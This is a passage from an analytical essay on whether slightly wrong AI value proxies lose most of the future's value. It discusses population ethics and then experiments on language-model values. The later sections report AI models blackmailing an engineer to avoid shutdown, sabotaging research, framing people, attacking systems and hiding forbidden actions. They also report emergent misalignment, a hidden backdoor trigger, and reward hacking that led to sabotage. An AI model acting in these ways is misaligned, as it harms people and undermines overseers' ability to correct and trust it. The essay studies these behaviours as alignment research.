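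This doesn't always hold, though. In the five-output model from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, both proxies have the same largest error, 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, choosing the sample the proxy scores highest from a growing number of samples raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. When the proxy overrates a common output, the true reward falls from the start, so it would be best not to optimize at all.

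The theorem about information fits a smooth proxy poorly. It assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so you learn nothing about one future from knowing that an almost identical one is good. But under human values, if a happy city is good, the same city with one more tree is probably good too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are independent.

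They argue that grouping wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so the designer would still have to provide for millions of groups. This is plausible for small groups but less so for broad ones. If a single group contained every future in which people were free, healthy and happy, a very capable agent could probably reach some part of it in almost any environment. The second factor in the calculation above would then fall from a million to about one, and the minimum would be only about 4 bits. But the theorem would apply to this group only if all those futures were about equally good, and some moral views hold that they differ enormously in value.

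## Whether value itself is forgiving of mistakes

A large group of good futures gives an agent a large target only if all of them are about equally good. That depends on how the true values combine the things that matter. Suppose happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and fairness each score between 0 and 1. The table compares a future with one serious flaw to a future that is slightly flawed in every respect.

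| Rule for combining the five scores | One at 0.1, four at 1 | All five at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If value is the average of several components, it falls only a little when one component is seriously flawed or when all of them are slightly flawed. If it is the minimum, as in Armstrong's autonomy example, one serious flaw is ruinous, but slight flaws everywhere do little harm. If it is the product, both kinds of mistake reduce it a lot.

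Even a product of scores degrades gracefully when the mistakes are small enough. With five scores of 0.99, the product is 0.95, so the loss is roughly the sum of the five errors. With a hundred scores of 0.99, the product is only 0.37, and each score would have to reach 0.999 to keep it at 0.90. The value lost by being nearly right therefore depends on how many separate things an agent has to get right and how wrong it is about each.

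### How narrow the target is

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes the most systematic case that value is unforgiving of mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, and ask how big the island is. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

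A moral view is easygoing if many possible futures come close in value to the best one, and fussy if few do. MacAskill and Moorhouse define fussiness by supposing that humanity survives but that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if a future that is mostly great by its standards would then have less than about a 1% chance of happening.

"No Easy Eutopia" doesn't treat it as obvious that the correct view is fussy, meaning that a few flaws can cost a future most of its potential value. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a common-sense utopia worth less than 0.5 would be worse than a coin toss between the two, which few people would accept at first. But the paper argues that a single flaw can easily destroy much of a society's value. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies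 with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today, the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion would each name a different catastrophe, but they could all agree that the modern world has wasted much of its potential.

This history is good evidence that people overlook serious moral mistakes, but weaker evidence that small mistakes lose a lot of value, because a society that permits slavery isn't nearly right about morality. A better example of a small mistake with large effects is an error in the discount rate, which is how much less weight a theory gives each year than the year before. Suppose two theories agree completely about what makes a year go well, but one discounts by 2% a year and the other doesn't discount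 at all. The discounting theory gives everything after the first 350 years about a thousandth of the total weight. An agent following it would sacrifice nearly all of a million-year future to make those 350 years 1% better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be roughly a product of many factors. In their model, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Even the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. They compare this to a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the most fortunate people.

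### Testing the product model

The model's result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If they are, the 99.99th percentile is a product of about 0.64, and the chance of a mostly great future, measured against that percentile, is about 0.6%. If the five factors always had the same value, the chance would be about 13%, and the average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17 even though no factor's own average had changed. Moorhouse points out in the forum discussion *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) that correlation can help in this way. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons well about one moral question probably reasons better about others too.

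In the same discussion, Carl Shulman objects that if value is the product of many factors, anyone who tries to improve the future will still get many of them wrong. They might raise its value from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible, a tenfold improvement that still leaves almost nothing. He thinks it matters more to protect futures in which better reasoning and bargaining would get things right systematically. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With a hundred it may be hopeless, but with five, someone might correct the last mistake in a society that already has the other four right.

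The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since a civilization might spread suffering wildlife through the universe or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive. A sum represents such futures more naturally, since enough suffering can outweigh everything else.

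The most important assumption here is that nobody is aiming at the target. An agent with a nearly right theory aims at it, so its factors would cluster near 1 instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 1. A narrow target therefore doesn't imply that such an agent would miss. But if its theory omits one factor entirely, the product could still fall almost to zero.

### Linear views

MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for easygoing views more systematically, by asking how the maximum value a civilization could achieve grows with its resources. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, doubling the resources doubles the maximum value, without limit. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

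On a linear view, a civilization that used every galaxy could still fall far short of the best possible future. Each region contributes its value independently, so there is some best way to use a unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect value per unit of resources to be heavy-tailed, which would mean that almost every other use achieves far less. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. They think Russell was probably exaggerating, and people's ratings of intensity may not measure value, so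 this evidence is thin.

Linear views are fussy about scale, but some mistakes still lose little value under them. If an agent misjudges the value of each use of resources by at most 10%, then by the earlier argument about weights it achieves at least about 82% of the best available value, however heavy the tail. An agent can lose far more if it is wrong about which things have value at all. For example, if it believed that a certain computation was blissful when the computation felt like nothing, it might fill every galaxy with that worthless computation.

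Linear views also have implications that make many people doubt them. The common-sense utopia is confined to one solar system, and there are about 10^22 stars within reach. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore about 10^17 times as good as having the utopia for certain. One way to avoid this conclusion is to put an upper limit on value.

### Bounded views

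A bounded view limits how good things can get. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, though, the view is almost the same in practice as a linear one. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can change only a tiny part of the total, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the universe contains *x* units of good things and its value is *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. If other civilizations have already produced one unit and humanity can add at most a millionth of a unit, using half of humanity's resources achieves 50.00001% of the possible gain.

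An easygoing view therefore has to limit the value of the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. It also needs a way to combine goods and bads. The table uses the same curve and measures resources in star systems, out of 10^22. One good star system, with no bad ones, gets halfway to the limit, and a bad star system counts equally in the other direction. The "separate" column applies the curve to the total goods and to the total bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. The "joint" column subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the curve.

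| Future | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system, the rest empty | 10^−22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One bad star system, the rest good | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% bad, 90% good | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Half bad, half good, plus one extra good one | 10^−22 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a view counts goods and bads separately, the goods reach their limit early, and extra goods can't make up for even a few bads. A single bad star system out of 10^22 is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. That is about the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion in wealth. The exact figure depends on the chosen curve, but the conclusion changes little. If it took a million bad star systems to get halfway to the lower limit, one bad system in every 10^16 would have the same effect.

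Views that count bads separately from goods support value fragility more strongly than linear views do. An agent might understand every kind of flourishing and almost every kind of suffering, but fail to notice that one rare type of mind can suffer. On a linear view, that mistake would remove very little of the value, but if bads are counted separately, it could remove half or more.

The joint view is easygoing, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think no other plausible kind of view is. They also think it has serious drawbacks. Because it counts only the difference humanity makes, it can favor an option that gives the universe as a whole a worse range of outcomes. It also implies that a future whose goods and bads balance exactly is as bad as extinction, yet adding one utopian star system to its millions of galaxies of misery and joy would make it mostly great.

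They add that a view with an upper limit on value has trouble with very bad futures. If value has no lower limit, the worst futures can outweigh the best many times over, so even a small chance of one makes extinction seem preferable. With a worst future of −10,000, as in the earlier table, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it cancels the value of getting the best future the rest of the time. If value has a lower limit, an agent in a terrible world has little left to lose by the view's standards, so it might risk astronomical amounts of further suffering for a modest chance of a good outcome.

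One way to avoid the tipping point may be to multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, as a reader, OscarD, suggests in the forum discussion. When joy and misery almost balance, the average is close to zero, so one extra utopia hardly matters. A future that is 10% bad and 90% good would score about 0.8, so the view remains easygoing. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed the simplest version of this view. He agrees that it avoids the tipping point but thinks it shares the other problems of joint views, including the tendency to favor extinction.

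The argument against easygoing views works by elimination, and it rests on judgments about which implications are unacceptable. It considers only views that can compare every pair of gambles and satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Fussy views have implications that are hard to accept too, such as that a tiny chance of a perfect future is better than a certain utopia. Someone who finds that harder to accept than a tipping point could reasonably keep an easygoing view.

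### Missing the best and ending with nothing

Measuring every future against the best feasible one affects which problems seem important. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that surviving futures achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average. Removing all risk of extinction would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Surviving futures need not be bleak under these assumptions, because the 10% is relative to the best feasible future.

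In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth 0.00001 on this scale may sound barren when it could be wonderful. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. By contrast, one of Yudkowsky's examples of value fragility is a universe without conscious experience, where nobody is glad to be alive. On a linear view, that universe and a common-sense utopia both lose nearly all possible value, but only the universe without experience leaves people with nothing they want.

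An agent that turned today's world into a common-sense utopia could therefore incur enormous regret, even though it had made things much better. Fussy views make high regret likely, but they give no reason to expect an outcome worse than the present.

The choice of percentile is also somewhat arbitrary. OscarD asks whether something important might happen in the best 0.01% of futures. In the product model, the 99.99th percentile is 0.64, so the best outcomes are up to 56% better than the "best feasible" one. If value is heavy-tailed, they could be better by a much larger factor, and the future assigned a value of 1 would itself be a near miss.

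### Theories that agree about today's choices

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasant experience. Some think it is getting what one wants, and others think it is having things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not one enjoys them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that these accounts have similar practical implications today, since health, education and money usually help with all three.

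This agreement may not last, because an advanced civilization could design minds that have one of these things without the others, such as minds in constant bliss that know nothing and have no friends, or minds that get everything they want but feel very little. Someone who values knowledge and friendship would consider a universe of blissful minds almost worthless, while a hedonist would consider a universe of rich, striving lives a great waste of resources.

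MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the present agreement much as Scott Alexander does, and add that many curves can pass through the same few points. For example, *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) give the same values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, but at *x* = 10 they give 10 and 5,050.

Total and average utilitarianism diverge in a similar way. *Population Ethics* notes that utilitarians agree on what to promote as long as the number of people is fixed, but disagree when their choices affect how many people will exist. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and a person who gets *r* units has welfare √*r* − 1. If there must be exactly 100 people, both theories recommend giving each of them 10 units.

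If the agent can also choose the size of the population, total utilitarianism recommends 250 people with a welfare of 1 each, while average utilitarianism recommends a single person with a welfare of about 31. By the total view, that person's world achieves 12% of the possible value. By the average view, the world of 250 people achieves about 3%. With a million units of resources, these figures fall to 0.4% and 0.1%, so each theory becomes a worse substitute for the other as the agent's power grows.

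### The value of variety

A recent debate concerns a theory that agrees with total utilitarianism in ordinary cases but recommends a very different future. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill from joint work with Christian Tarsney, starts with two worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, the same number of people are exact copies of the best-off person in the first. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but total utilitarianism favors the copies because their total welfare is higher.

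Most other theories of population ethics also imply that the world of copies is better than the varied world, because they include two principles. The first is that a world gets better if someone in it becomes better off and no one becomes worse off. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. By the first principle, the varied world would improve if everyone in it became as well off as the best-off person. By the second, this improved world is as good as the world of copies.

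In MacAskill's alternative, saturationism, the possible types of experience are like points on a color wheel. An experience lights up its own point and the area around it, and becomes less valuable as similar experiences light up the same area. The value of a world is the total positive light minus the total negative light. In a toy version with nine cells, a world of copies can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. MacAskill expects a realistic version to need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a tiny part of the wheel.

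The draft includes a curve on which the light grows almost exactly in proportion to welfare until the area is close to its limit. At half the limit, the curve differs from exact proportionality by about one part in 10,000. Someone who compared the two theories on populations below that level would find total utilitarianism almost perfect. But if welfare in the area rose to ten times the limit, total utilitarianism would overstate its value by a factor of ten, and the overstatement would keep growing as welfare increased. MacAskill compares this to Newton's physics, which works well except in unusual conditions.

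If saturationism is correct, total utilitarianism is a nearly right theory that would be disastrous to maximize. An agent maximizing it would fill the universe with copies of whatever life produced the most welfare per unit of resources, and so would realize very little of the possible variety of lives. In his reply to critics, *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026), MacAskill concludes that a nearly ideal future is a very narrow target. Even a future of joyful and diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of those lives were recognizably human. This gives Yudkowsky's boredom example a theoretical basis and undermines Grace's hope that an agent with slightly wrong values would do about as well as other people.

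The opposite mistake is to pursue variety when total utilitarianism is correct. An agent that made this mistake would lose little value if many kinds of life are nearly as good as the best one, but a lot if value per unit of resources is as heavy-tailed as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

Elliott Thornley objects that going from the copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that the principle behind this objection would also rule out any intrinsic value in art or nature. He also argues that most people would not choose to repeat their single best moment forever, even if they never got bored. *The Reified Referent* replies that the pleasure of novelty is already part of a person's welfare, so counting variety separately would count it twice. MacAskill's comparison with a single life is suggestive, but people may want variety within their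 own lives without caring whether a stranger elsewhere has had the same experience.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* accepts that the varied world is better but disputes the reason. It follows John Stuart Mill in treating different ways of living as experiments through which people discover what is worth wanting. On this view, no theorist can calculate the best future, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. A formula calibrated to one group's intuitions would only reproduce those intuitions. The criticism applies to any fixed proxy, including saturationism, and is a reason to leave future people room to change course.

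MacAskill acknowledges that suffering is the hardest problem for saturationism. If suffering saturates too, then in a world that already has enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can count as an improvement. If it doesn't saturate, tiny chances of enormous suffering can outweigh almost everything else. MacAskill thinks every alternative has some very implausible implication about extreme suffering. If he is right, nobody yet has a theory they could trust an agent to maximize in worlds with extreme suffering.

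### Getting closer to an ideal

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best. Their result challenges an assumption like the one often made by people who expect graceful degradation, that correcting a mistake in a theory brings its results closer to the best.

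Suppose a factory can sell *q* units at a price of 10 − *q* each. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 worth of pollution harm. The true value of making *q* units, counting the owner, the customers and the people harmed by pollution, is 4*q* − *q*²/2. It is highest at 4 units, where it equals 8. An agent that cares only about the owner's profit maximizes 8*q* − *q*², so it also makes 4 units. It ignores both the customers and the pollution, and the two mistakes happen to cancel.

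If someone corrects only the first mistake, the agent maximizes 8*q* − *q*²/2 and makes 8 units. The true value falls to zero because the harm from pollution cancels the benefit. The corrected theory's stated principles are closer to the truth, but its uniform error is larger. For outputs up to 8 units, the largest gap between the proxy and the true value rises from 8 to 32. The limit on regret from uniform error still holds, but adding a correct principle to a theory doesn't always reduce that error.

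The philosopher Gerald Gaus develops a related idea in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagines a landscape of possible societies in which similar societies are neighbors and more just ones stand on higher ground. If each feature of a society contributes separately to justice, the landscape is a single smooth mountain, and each improvement leads closer to the ideal. If the effect of each feature depends on many of the others, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks, and a society very similar to the ideal may be much less just than one that is quite different.

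For example, suppose a society must decide whether to let digital minds vote and whether to limit how fast they can copy themselves. Doing both is worth 1 and doing neither is worth 0.6. Limiting copying without giving them votes is worth 0.5. Giving them votes without limiting copying is worth only 0.3, because they soon outnumber everyone else and control the government. A society that does neither can't reach the ideal by making one improvement at a time, because either change alone makes it worse off. A powerful agent could make both changes at once, but if its theory were wrong only about copying, it would give digital minds votes without limiting copying and leave the society worse off.

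Gaus calls the resulting dilemma the Choice. A society may have to decide between a nearby improvement and a step in the opposite direction, towards the ideal. He thinks people understand societies similar to their own much better than distant ones, which is a reason to distrust confident descriptions of the ideal. A participant in the discussion with Moorhouse raises this problem for *Better Futures*, asking why people should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society they have. Moorhouse replies that aiming for a great future is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and that the action with the highest expected value isn't always right. He hopes both approaches will lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

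## How well language models have learned human values

Experiments can partly settle how wrong a real proxy would be. Language models are networks trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. They are the closest thing to a general learned value model that people can test. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic about alignment.

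Barnett starts with an old example of Yudkowsky's. Someone wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre, so a genie throws her out. The wisher also wanted her to be alive and unburned, and many other things nobody would think to list. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, where a magic broom ordered to fill a cauldron floods the room. GPT-4 rarely makes such mistakes. It generally does what people mean, even when they say something slightly different, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

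Barnett claims that MIRI expected trouble with value identification, which means producing a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. Value identification takes more than understanding, because an AI that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when people ask, and Barnett puts its accuracy close to that of an average person. He expects people to be able to ask a later model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate human value function, meaning one about as good as human judgment.

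Barnett's evidence for what MIRI expected is MIRI's own writing. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a summary that Barnett largely accepts, a commenter asks readers to imagine hearing in 2000 that a 100-line program could specify human values perfectly. By 2023 something like that program existed, but it was part of an enormous network and grasped human values only about as well as an 85th-percentile person.

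### What the replies dispute

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He says the complexity of human values matters because somebody has to get those values into the AI's preferences. In his view, nobody knows a reliable way to get anything into those preferences, and getting in something detailed is harder and more dangerous than getting in something simple.

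Barnett answers that the detail no longer has to be specified separately, because a short instruction to ask GPT what is good can replace it. One reply points out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. A defender of Barnett finds the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the AI, while a language model inside the AI would share the AI's knowledge and could follow its reasoning.

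Another commenter suggests measuring how complex a goal is given what the network already knows. Suppose human values would take a million bits to write out from scratch, but the network already represents them as one of a billion concepts. Picking out one concept in a billion takes only about 30 bits. This supports Barnett, since training is much more likely to find a 30-bit goal than a million-bit one. But "what people would approve of if asked" is probably also among the billion concepts, and it takes no more bits to pick out. The two concepts agree in most training cases, so a short description doesn't ensure that training finds the right one.

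Soares's objection to Barnett matters most for graceful degradation. Barnett assumes an ordinary person can identify what is worth optimizing for, so a model as good as a person could too. Soares denies that ordinary people can do this, at least directly and in a form that someone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He thinks sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for instance by telling the AI to work out what they would want after long reflection. If he is right, a model's judgments could match a human's perfectly and still be unsafe to maximize.

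Barnett and MIRI disagree partly because they often mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the answers people give when asked about particular outcomes, which GPT-4 can supply. MIRI often means what people would conclude after much more thought under better conditions, and their present answers are only indirect evidence of that.

Both sides have made concessions. Barnett grants that GPT-4 may not care about human values, that value identification is not completely solved, and that he has no strong evidence about how hard it is to make an AI care. Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. Yudkowsky considers it slightly good news that language models may end up at the centre of advanced AI, because ordinary sentences might then be essential to its thinking. He considers the opacity of deep learning much worse news.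 He also grants that a perfect evaluator of outcomes could simplify some approaches to alignment, though he expects those approaches to fail for other reasons.

Some commenters doubt the distinction between predicting values and having them. One asks what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences, when it also acts on them. Another thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly. They would have to generalize correctly to new situations and keep working under far more optimization pressure. Experiments can provide some evidence about how well models generalize.

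### Agreement on ordinary cases

Models agreed closely with people on standard moral questions even before GPT-4. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. The scenarios had already been published, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but the result still suggests that it had learned a lot about how people make moral judgments.

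In a later study, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) showed Americans advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how the advice strikes readers, and a model that had only learned to sound wise would also do well, so the result is weaker evidence of good values than the correlation is.

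A correlation of 0.95 means that the human averages account for about 90% of the variation in the model's ratings. That is impressive for a psychology experiment but would be much less reassuring in a proxy that someone planned to maximize. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated that even a higher correlation doesn't make strong selection safe if the errors follow a power law. Nobody knows whether language models' errors do, and the correlation alone can't rule it out.

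In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. He says that choosing between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after idealized reflection and what a median human would want is a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. This is close to Grace's standard, on which an AI does well enough if its values fall within the human range. His view is one informed person's impression, though, and he remains very worried about future systems.

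### The same case in different words

A person's verdict on a moral dilemma should not depend on whether the question asks about acting or refraining. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested whether this holds for several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They began by comparing the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they preferred doing nothing more strongly than the people did when a rule conflicted with better consequences.

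In a second experiment with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reversed the wording of the questions. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so they often changed their decision when only the wording changed. People didn't show this bias. A third experiment with 491 people found the same problems in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Results like these set a minimum for a model's error rate, even if nobody knows the right answers. If a model answers no to both acting and refraining, one of the two answers is wrong whichever choice is better. So if a model gives contradictory answers to 40% of such pairs, at least 20% of its answers are wrong. The error rate could be far higher, because consistent mistakes produce no contradictions.

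Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. The company's attempt to make the model helpful and cautious seems to have distorted judgments that the model had learned reasonably well from text. This is somewhat encouraging. Companies can change that training, and the models in the study are now well behind the best ones, so newer systems may not have the same biases.

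Sensitivity to wording matters more when a language model is used as a value function than when it is used as an adviser, because the model scores descriptions of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. If two descriptions of the same future get different scores, an agent that writes its own plans can raise its score by rewording the plans.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

In most tests of moral judgment, a model is asked what someone else should do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran tests in which the model itself had to act. In one fictional scenario, an AI working with a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models and models from other companies sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer. The same models would presumably have condemned blackmail if a user had asked about it.

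Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with users in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model met a situation its safety training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

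They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
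| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behavior helped surprisingly little, although they closely resembled the test. Adding good reasons helped much more. The advice in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. The quality of the reasons also mattered, since misconduct rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values.

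The model trained on advice also did best in a broader set of automated tests that didn't resemble either kind of training. Training on the temptations themselves transferred less well. Anthropic had trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so judging it by the blackmail test alone would have badly underestimated its error.

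In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of values and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later training. But the model gave somewhat different answers when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed, so it had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

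Examples of good behavior can also fail to determine which values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples. Two models could then train on identical examples and learn different values. This demonstrates, in real networks, the problem that many curves can pass through the same few points. It also suggests a remedy, because the documents influenced which values the models learned.

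Other work shows that developers can fix many faults once they know how to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that corrections can work beyond the cases used to make them, but all ten faults already had public tests.

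Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, is less encouraged by the overall record. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of many methods, which found that most of the obvious ones transferred badly. Values can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but developers can't yet rely on this.

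### When narrow training changes everything

The best-known evidence that a small change in training data can cause a large change in a model's conduct comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

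Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as flawed, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. So the spread of bad conduct seems to have depended on what the code implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it, not on the code alone.

One explanation is that a language model learns many characters from human writing, and further training selects among them. Suppose a malicious character is a thousand times less likely than a helpful one before this training, and each example of hidden sabotage is twice as likely to come from the malicious character as from the helpful one. After 10 examples the two are about equally likely, and after 20 the malicious one is about a thousand times more likely. The training never mentions slavery or deception, but both are part of the malicious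 character. If the user in each example asks for the flawed code, a helpful character would supply it too, so the examples are no longer evidence of malice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found support for this explanation inside the network. It identified patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned characters, one of which had a particularly strong influence on whether the model behaved badly. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a related effect, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to attempt sabotage. This effect largely disappeared when the models' instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable.

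On this reading, models also learn the different parts of good conduct together. That would explain why training on advice about other people's dilemmas reduced blackmail, and why stories about ordinary difficult conversations also helped. It would also make Yudkowsky's classic examples less likely. Human writing contains few characters who share all of humanity's values except boredom, so training would be unlikely to select one.

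The earlier calculation gave an AI a separate 99% chance of getting each of a hundred values right. If the AI instead learns the values as a whole, it gets them all right 99% of the time and all wrong 1% of the time. If a single mistake ruins everything, this raises the expected value from 37% to 99%. If each mistake loses only its own share of the value, the expected value stays at 99%, but the AI now has a 1% chance of losing everything at once. So the experiments count against both smoothness in training and the idea of a mind that is good in every way but one.

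The evidence that models learn whole characters is incomplete. The models that Betley and colleagues trained still gave good answers most of the time. In another experiment, their model misbehaved only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and seemed normal otherwise. Lindsey observed that character training often has only narrow effects, which also fits badly with the idea that conduct changes all at once. A network may hold several characters and switch between them depending on the context, as Claude apparently did when the story gave it another name.

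### Beyond the cases people can judge

Language models have made it much less plausible that a learned value model would omit something as basic as whether people want to be alive. Their average error on familiar moral questions is low, and in the best experiments it stays fairly low in situations unlike those in their training data. This is what we would expect from Grace's comparison with faces, and it is better than many people expected before such models existed.

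These experiments can't establish the uniform error, because they only sample outcomes. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below about 0.3%. An agent that makes a million such decisions could still fail up to 3,000 times. The limit also applies only to cases like the tests, and an agent that searches for the highest score may reach very different ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their main scenarios, but they say they can't rule out others in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

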